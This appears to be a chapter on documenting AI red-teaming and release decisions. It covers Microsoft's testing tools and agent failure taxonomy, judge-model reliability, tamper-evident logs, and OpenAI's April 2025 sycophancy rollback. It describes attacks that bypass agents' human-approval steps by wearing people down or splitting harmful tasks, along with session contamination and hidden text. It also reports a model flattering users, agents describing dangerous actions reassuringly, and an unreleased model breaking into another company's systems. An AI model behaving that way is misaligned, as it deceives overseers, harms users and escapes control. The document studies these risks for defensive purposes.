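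Security organisations have done more than AI developers to share flaw reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or passed them to competitors. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports through FLARE-AI, although the tool remains voluntary. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, went further in May by announcing that it would release its public disclosures as a weekly dataset (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). Each entry identifies the affected model, the type of weakness and the researcher who found it, and a vetted subset includes the prompts and responses.

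Testers' legal protection depends largely on each developer's own rules. Longpre and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours in 2026, and warned that even with a better reporting form, testers could be liable for what their reports contain.

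## Microsoft's red team and the software that logs tests

A standard form for reporting flaws is as useful inside a company as outside it. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group set up in 2018, tests products that other teams build, so its findings have to make sense to engineers who never saw the attack. Microsoft (2025) reported that the group had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants.

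### Five parts of a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who wrote up the team's lessons, divide a finding into five parts: the system, the actor whom the tester imitates, the techniques, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. The scheme fits cases as different as these two of theirs:

| Part | Chatbot case | Video case |
|---|---|---|
| System | A chatbot | An app that processes video with generative AI |
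| Actor | A user in distress | An attacker |
| Technique | Long conversations about depression or self-harm | Uploading a specially made file |
| Weakness | Inadequate safety training | An outdated software component |
| Impact | Possible harm to the user's mental health | Possible access to internal systems |

The form has a field for the actor rather than the attacker, so it can also record harm that nobody intended, as in the first case, where the user wants help. Listing the weakness separately from the technique helps engineers fix the underlying fault. In the video case, updating the component would stop every file that exploits the same fault, whereas blocking the tester's file would stop only one attack.

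The five parts do not cover how often a failure happens, who has to fix it or whether the fix worked. Other groups at Microsoft measure and manage the harms that the red team finds. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises other organisations to finish a first round of manual attacks before measuring anything, and warns them not to treat individual examples as evidence of how common a harm is.

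### What the team automated and what it left to people

In 2024 the team released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which anyone can use and modify. PyRIT sends attacks in bulk, rewrites them in different forms and scores the replies. This lets a small team try far more variations than it could type by hand, and repeat each one enough times to account for how a model's answers to the same prompt can vary.

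Bullwinkel and colleagues still wanted people for work that depends on specialist knowledge, such as judging medical advice, and for harms that depend on language and culture. They also thought that only people could fully assess how a chatbot's reply might affect someone in distress. People also choose which risks to test.

Microsoft's planning guide recommends a simpler set-up for teams without much software. An organiser assigns specialists to the harms they know about, adds some ordinary users, and considers swapping assignments between rounds to get fresh ideas. Testers enter their results in a shared spreadsheet, recording the date, the prompt, a description or screenshot of the output, and an identifier if there is one. They can read each other's entries, which helps them avoid duplicating work and may inspire new attacks.

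A spreadsheet is a reasonable start, but the suggested entries omit the tester and the exact model version. Six months later, an engineer might not be able to tell whether a failure came from the current model or one the company had since replaced. Anyone with access can also overwrite a cell.

### Testing agents in 2026

Much of the team's recent work has been on agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026), the team added seven categories of failure after a year of testing agents in use. One is session contamination, in which an attacker plants information early on that distorts the agent's later decisions. Another covers hidden text or images that mislead an agent operating a computer through its screen. Microsoft wants red teams to treat testing for the new categories as mandatory.

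Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Many agents have to ask a person before taking a risky step. Testers got around this by wearing people down with requests, or by splitting a harmful job into steps that each looked harmless. Some attacks needed no human action after somebody started the agent. Microsoft gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often such attacks failed.

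Because of these attacks, a team has to store the whole session, including every tool the agent used, what it had stored in memory and the exact wording of each approval request. An annotator who sees only the agent's last reply may miss the harm, and an agent can describe a dangerous action in reassuring terms when it asks for approval.

The team has also begun to rely more on outsiders. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) announced a network of specialists who will take part directly in tests that need particular languages or technical knowledge. Microsoft also made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, leaving researchers free to choose their questions. It is unclear from the announcement whether specialists who join a test may publish what they find.

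### What PyRIT and Inspect store

PyRIT keeps its results in a database. According to Microsoft's documentation, the database records each message's timestamp, position in the conversation and role, such as user or system. PyRIT stores an attack's text before and after any automatic rewriting, such as translation into another language, so an engineer can see how the text changed and test whether the original wording also works.

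Each score has its own entry, with the verdict, the reasons, the scorer's configuration and a link to the message. Another entry summarises the attack, with its goal, method, number of turns, final reply and outcome (success, failure or undetermined). Microsoft also tells developers to include PyRIT's version number in new kinds of entry, because an update could change the results.

Inspect is the evaluation tool of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It writes a log file for each task, which might be a set of attacks or an ordinary benchmark. According to AISI's *Log Files*, the file holds the task, model, settings and overall results, followed by the input, output and score of every sample. An interrupted run also leaves a log, so AISI advises users to check that a run finished before analysing its log.

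By default, Inspect logs every conversation but stores the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. A team that may later have to prove exactly what its software sent should switch on full logging. Inspect also stores the IDs that many model providers assign to requests, so a reviewer can compare the log with the provider's own records, if the provider keeps them.

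The tools differ most in how they handle corrections. In PyRIT, a user can change an attack's outcome from success to failure in place, and Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention a history of such changes. Inspect's score editor keeps the original score and every later one, and lets the person making the change give a name and a reason. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes similar records for settings changed during a run and for samples declared invalid. However, the function that makes an invalid sample valid again takes neither a name nor a reason.

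Inspect's edit history helps colleagues understand each other's corrections, but it is weak protection against dishonesty. The editor types in the author's name as ordinary text, and anyone who can write to the file can replace all of its contents.

### A sample record

In the invented exercise from the beginning, a tester asked a chatbot after a long role-play whether a person was typing, and it claimed to be human in six of 50 conversations. The following example, with invented names and dates, records one of those six and shows what a complete record needs.

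| Field | Entry | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "Claims to be human", version 3, conversation 17 of 50 | PyRIT or Inspect |
| Model version | Chat-2, build 412 | PyRIT or Inspect |
| System prompt | Full text of "Friendly assistant", version 8 | PyRIT or Inspect, if the tester can see it |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, no tools, safety filter on | PyRIT or Inspect, plus a note on the filter |
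| Tester | T-14, with the written instructions | A label in PyRIT or metadata in Inspect |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 UTC | PyRIT or Inspect |
| Transcript | All 23 messages | PyRIT or Inspect |
| Score | Broke the rule: yes, no; arbitrator: yes | PyRIT or Inspect |
| Scorer | Annotators A-03 and A-11, arbitrator R-02, rule version 5 | PyRIT or Inspect, with added notes |
| Severity | Moderate: could mislead a lonely user, but takes a long set-up | Issue tracker |
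| Owner | Head of model training | Issue tracker |
| Fix | 9 March: new training examples, build 419 | Issue tracker |
| Retest | 12 March, by T-22: no false claims in 50 conversations, but the model interrupts bedtime stories; finding still open | New transcripts, linked from the tracker |

The result of a test can depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, and on the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary. If T-14 had tested the finished app from outside, neither tool could have captured the system prompt, and the developer would have had to add it later.

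Codes such as T-14 keep testers' names out of a file that many people may read. Someone has to keep the list that links codes to people for as long as the record is kept, and how long that is may depend on the law.

PyRIT has no field for severity, so a company that moves its results into an issue tracker needs another way to rate them. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, bases the rating on the outcome of each attack. According to DefectDojo's *PyRIT*, the program records a successful attack as a high-severity finding and an undetermined one as a low-severity finding that a person needs to review. It does not import failed attacks.

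This is a sensible way to sort a long list but a poor way to reach a final judgement. The false claim to be human would be rated "high" until the safety specialist changed it to "moderate". The 44 conversations in which the model behaved properly would never reach the tracker, so a team using this arrangement must also keep the original database.

### How AI attackers and judges work together

A PyRIT attack can use three models. A person writes the goal, and the attacker model turns it into a message to the target, the model under test. A scorer model then rates the target's reply. If the attack has failed, the attacker reads the reply and tries a different message, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Microsoft's documentation lists the target, attacker and scorer as separate components, so a reviewer can check whether one model filled two of these roles.

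Microsoft also sells this kind of testing as a service, in which an automated red team checks a customer's agents for risks such as leaking sensitive data (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft recommends using the service when choosing a model, during development, before release and on a schedule afterwards. Scheduled runs can catch failures that an update has brought back, and few companies could afford to have people check for these every week.

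Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and the attacker stops at the first flagged reply. Against a model that never gives a harmful reply, an attacker with 30 attempts would still have a 45% chance of "succeeding" (1 − 0.98³⁰), if the judge's errors were independent. People therefore need to read the reported successes before counting them, especially those that came after many attempts.

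The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT has no built-in way to represent an agent's memory and permissions or to run its tools. It also does not produce formal reports. A tester has to add the information about the agent and write an account that a manager can use.

Some companies are automating the next stages as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes a Microsoft product for defending customers' computer systems. Red agents look for ways to attack, blue agents decide which ones matter, and green agents make repairs. Agents built on the same model could make the same mistakes, even though they do different jobs. If the blue agent wrongly dismisses a weakness, the green agent will have nothing to repair, and a person will find the mistake only by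 reading some of the dismissed cases.

### How the judging rule changes the result

The comparison of eight automated judges by Wan and colleagues also shows where each one differed from the human annotator, who counted 48 successes. The 1,040 responses came from one attack on two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate |
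|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |

A researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier would probably conclude that Llama-2 was easier to attack than Llama-3, and one who used only OpenAI Moderation would probably conclude the opposite. The human's labels show little difference between the two models. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 successes the human counted on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human had not counted as successes, and 32 of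 those appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons.

The GPT-4o judge without criteria counted 48 successes, the same number as the human, but 16 of them were wrong and it missed another 16. These errors cancelled out, so its overall success rate matched the human's. If its findings were sent to engineers, however, a third of them would be false alarms, and a third of the real failures would never reach the engineers.

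The rules also differ. The simplest judge counts a response as a success if it contains none of 37 phrases associated with refusals. The list includes "never" and "is not", so dangerous instructions that warned the reader never to skip a step would count as a refusal. A judge that looks only for refusals could also make the opposite mistake and count a harmless response as a success. In one case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce, and the human annotator counted this as a failed attack.

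The annotator's rule depended on the severity of the request. For weapons and hacking, an attack counted as successful if the model agreed and provided steps, even if they would not work. Fake news had to be believable enough to cause harm. Someone else could reasonably require working instructions for weapons requests, and would report a lower success rate from the same transcripts.

The choice of judge made less difference when the gap between attacks was large. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. All eight judges rated it far more successful than the first attack, although the success rates they reported ranged from 66% to 97%. A developer can probably rely on any of these judges to rank a strong defence above a very weak one, but a claim that failures fell from 5% to 4% needs much closer checking.

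Wan and colleagues recommend publishing the rule, the judge's exact instructions, the model version and any cutoff. They also recommend repeating close comparisons with a second judge, which is easier when transcripts are stored. In Inspect, a team can score an old log again with a different judge, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a choice between overwriting the log and creating a new file. A team that creates a new file can show a reviewer both verdicts.

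PyRIT gives similar attacks a shared identifier so that users can group them, but the identifier does not depend on the scorer. Two attacks in the same group may have had different scorers, so comparing their success rates could be misleading.

### How reliable judge models are

Several 2026 studies report that judge models do about as well as people. For *Intent Laundering* (2026), three experts and a judge model rated 100 responses as safe or unsafe. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 90%, while pairs of experts agreed on an average of 82%. The researchers concluded that the judge was reliable.

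The comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority verdict is more reliable than one person's. If each expert is independently right 90% of the time, two experts will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), as in the study. The majority of three will be right about 97% of the time, so an equally accurate fourth expert would agree with it on about 88% of responses. On these assumptions, the judge's 90% is roughly what another expert would have achieved, which is still a good result.

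*Chain of Risk* (2026) makes the fairer comparison, between individual judge models and individual people. On 80 examples, the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, by every measure. The kappa between judges and people was 0.74 for final responses. But the researchers balanced the sample across ratings, and harmful responses are much rarer in most red-team exercises.

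In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a free classifier from Meta, agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90. All five of its errors overstated the attack's success. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, it agreed with the human on 97.8% of responses, but its kappa was only 0.79, and 20 of the 65 responses it flagged were false alarms. Successes were rare in that comparison, so even a low false alarm rate accounted for a large share of its flags. The researchers had also left the usual list of hazards out of Llama Guard's instructions, which may have reduced its accuracy.

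A team should therefore test its judge on transcripts from its own exercise. Reading everything the judge flagged will reveal the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find. If there are ten real failures among 9,000 conversations that the judge passed, a person who reads 300 at random has about a 29% chance of seeing at least one.

Using several judges helps here because people can concentrate on the responses the judges disagree on. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 responses and accepted ten. The remaining 112, about a ninth of the total, included 39 of the 48 responses that the human marked as successes, so a person could have found most of the successes by reading only those. People with the right language or expertise have to do the reading, and they also need to check some of the other responses at random, because all the judges may make the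 same mistake.

### Hash chains

Even a correct verdict is of little use to a reviewer if somebody could have changed it later. PyRIT's users can edit entries or erase the whole database, and Inspect's users can overwrite a log. An append-only log lets people add entries but not alter or remove them, and a hash chain is a way to check whether anyone has done either.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each code from the new entry together with the previous code:

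code 3 = hash(entry 3 + code 2)

This example uses the bedtime-story chatbot and invented four-character codes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Original code | Code after somebody edits entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: six false claims in 50 conversations | 7c1e | b240 |
| 2 | 9 March: engineer adds training examples | 05fa | e913 |
| 3 | 12 March: no false claims in 50 conversations | a8d3 | 4f6b |

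Suppose a manager later changes "six" to "two" in the first entry. The entry's text now gives the code b240, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will notice. The manager could hide the change by recalculating all three codes, which would make the chain look consistent again. But if the company had sent the code a8d3 to an outside reviewer on 12 March, the reviewer would see that the chain now ends in 4f6b instead. The same check would reveal a deleted entry.

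The reviewer needs the latest code. Someone who had received only 05fa, on 9 March, could not detect a change to the third entry. A company can send out codes often because the codes reveal almost nothing about the attacks. The latest code shows only that something has changed, so the reviewer also needs an older copy of the log or the earlier codes to find the altered entry.

PyRIT calculates SHA-256 hashes of its configurations to identify matching set-ups. When it loads a configuration, it recalculates the hash and ignores the stored one, so these hashes do not protect the record. To protect it, a team could export its results each evening, hash the file together with the previous day's hash, and give the new hash to somebody outside the project.

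A chain can't reveal a test that nobody logged. A tester could run 500 conversations, dislike the result, and log only a second attempt with 50. A chain also can't show whether an entry was true when somebody wrote it. Numbering the planned conversations and logging the plan before the first attack makes some omissions visible, because a missing conversation 18 would leave a gap between 17 and 19. Automatic logging prevents the tester from choosing which conversations to log. Neither measure will detect attacks run with different software, though the model provider's own list of requests might.

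### Proposals for verifiable evaluations

*Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further by describing a way to prove that a particular test produced a published result. The auditor and the developer load the model, the test program and the data into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. After the test runs there, the hardware signs a statement identifying what ran, and the result goes into a public registry. Users can later check that they are using the model that passed. The developer never has to hand over the model, and the auditor can keep the test questions secret. A prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1.

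*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes an append-only log for agencies that use a language model to assess funding applications. An applicant could verify that the agency used the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, and that nobody had altered the application or the output. The log would use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. A reviewer can then use about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, instead of recalculating the whole chain. Much of this could apply to red-teaming, with a transcript in place of the application and a judge model in place of the assessor.

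Both methods prove which program ran, but not that it was a good test. If a judge mistakes a refusal for a bomb recipe, the hardware will certify the wrong result. Users also have to trust the manufacturer of the hardware. A developer could still run the test privately on many versions of a model and register only the best result, unless the rules required it to register every attempt in advance.

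Red-teaming is also harder to certify than a benchmark, whose questions are written in advance, because a human tester chooses each message after reading the last reply. Secure hardware could certify the messages and replies in a session, but not what the tester was thinking or which attacks they considered and dropped. Companies also currently have no common way to exchange verifiable records. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, found that no single format for audit logs was yet in broad use.

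## From testers' notes to release at OpenAI

Even with a tamper-proof log of what testers found, somebody has to decide whether to release the model. In November 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described how it recruits outside testers and what it does with their findings. Six months later it explained why it had released an update that some of its own testers had doubts about.

### Turning experts' findings into tests

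OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses them. Staff list what they don't yet know about a model and who might misuse it, then look for people with the right expertise. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misleading images and bias. Staff choose the initial subjects because they have seen the early test results, and the experts can then add others.

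OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the experts see, and each version can answer different questions.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model is capable of | How safe the finished product will be |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | How safe the finished product will be |
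| Before release, safeguards in the model and the software around it | Whether filters and similar protections work | How well OpenAI will detect and stop misuse by real users |
| After release | How the whole product performs | Anything in time to protect the first users |

Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model or added safeguards. The warning is fair, but it also gives developers an easy way to dismiss awkward findings. The only way to find out whether a finding still holds is to repeat the attack on the version the public will get.

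Outside experts usually report their findings in a set format that includes the prompt and the output, or the whole conversation, along with a category, an initial risk level and notes on how they chose that level. OpenAI then decides whether one of its policies covers the example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, the company can write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but they describe no arbitrator like the ones in Google DeepMind's STAR exercise. Their list of common entries, like Microsoft's five-part scheme, omits who must fix the problem and whether the fix worked.

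OpenAI can keep using testers' findings after the exercise ends by turning them into automatic tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI took some of their prompts and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten each one. OpenAI can rerun such a test on every new version with little effort. But because GPT-4 was used both to write prompts and to judge how they were handled, any blind spot it had could have affected both steps.

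Some problems arose without an attack. People testing GPT-4o's speech feature noticed that the model sometimes began imitating the user's voice. In response, OpenAI added safeguards and a test for departures from the approved voices.

Ahmad and colleagues write in their conclusion that red-teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". In other words, someone outside the company should decide how much risk is too much, and someone should be accountable for what happens to each finding. OpenAI had no such threshold or accountability for the problem that appeared in ChatGPT five months later.

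### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it every few months. For that month's update, engineers changed how the model used memory, gave it fresher data and added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, but also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

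The automated tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version, which staff called HH, and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, add that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. HH had beaten a handful of other candidates, all of which had scored well on intelligence and safety.

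The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would get good ratings in both training and the trial. The automated scores in Anthropic's 2022 exercise had the same weakness.

A small trial is also bad at detecting rare harm. If an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 people will probably include no more than one or two cases, too few to visibly change an average rating. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the rollback, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At the same hypothetical rate, the update would seriously harm 50,000 of them.

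OpenAI also had experts try each new model by hand before launch, an exercise it called a "vibe check". Some said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI's account does not mention red-teaming the update, and the company reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests was under way and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

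It is unclear how precisely the testers described the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal warning. Anyone with a dated record of what the testers reported, and to whom, could check whether it did.

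OpenAI then chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its account attributes the decisions to "we" throughout and names no one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not identify the person who approved it either.

### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

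OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was still sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was known as GG, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with delusions.

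The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update cannot have caused all of these cases, because it was in full use for only a few days. But the cases suggest that excessive agreement can seriously harm users, and that OpenAI had reason to test for it much earlier.

In its longer statement, OpenAI promised to:

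- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before every launch
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial had gone well
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

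The second promise is the most important because it addresses the decision to launch. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught this fault, but nobody may have a test for the next one. However, the promise is incomplete, since OpenAI did not say who would have the authority to block a launch or whether anyone would have to record a tester's objection. The commercial pressure also remained. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

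### Whether a written objection would have helped

Recording in a memo that the model felt off would probably not have stopped the update, because writing down the testers' doubts would not have made them less subjective. By OpenAI's own account, whoever made the decision already knew about the doubts and discounted them as subjective.

A more specific objection might have had a better chance. Suppose a tester writes 20 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, finishing them all before seeing any replies to rule out cherry-picking. The tester then sends each prompt to the old version and the new version. The old version praises five of the plans and the new one praises 14. If the two versions were equally likely to praise such plans, the new one would lead by at least this much in only about one test in 200. The test might take an afternoon. A manager could still decide that the extra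 praise did not matter, but could no longer dismiss the complaint as a feeling.

The manager's reply belongs in the record too. A manager who has to write and sign "I am releasing this despite the testers' objection because..." may think harder about the reason. A signed reply would also have shown who decided.

Recording dissent has drawbacks. In a large company somebody will dislike almost every update, and managers who receive an objection each time will soon stop reading them carefully. One remedy is to track whose objections turn out to be right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if it had kept the testers' objections to each, it could have begun to learn whose doubts were usually justified. Lawyers may also worry that written objections will be used as evidence. OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025, and a written warning that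 it had overruled would be very useful to the plaintiffs. This risk gives a company a reason to keep such conversations informal, which is one reason not to let the company decide whether to record them.

### Less time for testing

Testers need time to turn a hunch into evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess some new models, when they had previously had months. According to the report, people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

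The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A computer can run thousands of prepared prompts overnight, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases. But automation saves the most time on failures that people already know how to test for. An expert who thinks a model is behaving oddly still has to find out why. The sycophancy case fits this pattern, although OpenAI has not attributed it to a lack of time.

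### Who can stop a release

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April 2025, ten days before the company finished releasing the GPT-4o update. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. An update that made ChatGPT more flattering would probably not have needed approval under these rules.

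For a model that does fall under them, staff run automated tests and compile a report on what it can do. If the model is capable enough to need special protections, they prepare a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

| Who | What they do | Power to stop a release |
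|---|---|---|
| Testers and evaluation staff | Provide the evidence | None |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the evidence and makes a recommendation | None, and management can decide without it |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints | Accepts the remaining risk and makes the decision | Yes |
| Board of directors | Reviews decisions through its Safety and Security Committee | Yes, by reversing a decision |

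The Safety Advisory Group can therefore sign off on a conclusion, such as that the safeguards are good enough, but it can't stop a release. If it concluded that they were not good enough and the chief executive disagreed, the release could go ahead. OpenAI explicitly rules out any power for the group to "filibuster".

A recommendation can still have some force because OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the group could not easily keep it secret from the staff. However, management also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and might not reappoint a member who objected too often. The framework does not name the members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article that appeared when OpenAI published the framework, argued that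 the departure of safety-minded leaders had made this formal structure more important even as it became more opaque.

The board has more power but is further removed from each release. Its safety committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls safety the one narrow area in which the nonprofit kept total control after OpenAI restructured. Under the framework, the committee can see the process and review decisions, but it does not vote before each release. If the directors first learned of a problem after millions of people had started using a model, they could withdraw it but could not prevent the early harm.

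OpenAI still sets its own thresholds, although Ahmad and colleagues asked in 2024 for thresholds that would come from outside the company. It may even lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more careful than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first one.

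In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new laws. Staff must now document why they consider a model's risks acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This record could be very useful to a later reviewer, who could check whether any of those conditions had occurred. For details of who approves a release, the document refers readers to the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach.

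In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had started to rewrite that framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during a test and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be extremely capable at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The existing framework remained in use during the rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first model to get that rating under the framework.

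There was also a dispute about who was left to do the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said it still had the team. Whether the team still existed affects how much an approval is worth, because a committee that only reads reports depends on the people who write them.

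### Rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided the decision differently. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but they did not have to ask for approval. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

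The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave the release decision to a company governance body. Once a model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google DeepMind could not release it generally until that body had found the written safety case adequate. This is formally a stronger arrangement than an advisory group, because the body can block a release, but how much stronger it is in practice depends on who sits on the body and whether they are also responsible for the product's success.

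In all three companies, insiders made the final decision. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was admitting embedded assessors from four outside organisations to evaluate its models and safeguards.

### A trial that skipped the board

An approval body can also lose its power if a company does not treat a trial as a release. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review important launches. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of its search engine Bing containing GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small trials that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the trials in advance,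 but that the board approved them later.

Those trials involved real users, though not many. A later approval could not protect them, and the board may have found it harder to refuse something that had already happened. OpenAI's A/B tests raise a similar problem, because some users get a new model before the company has made its final decision. OpenAI wrote that it runs its safety checks first, but this helps only with the harms that the checks cover. A company could close this gap by requiring approval before the first outside user sees a model, with lighter rules for small trials. Microsoft's mistaken denial is also a reason to log the exact model version used in each trial, since its spokesman evidently could not establish at first what Bing had been running.

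### Vetoes and dissent reports in 2026

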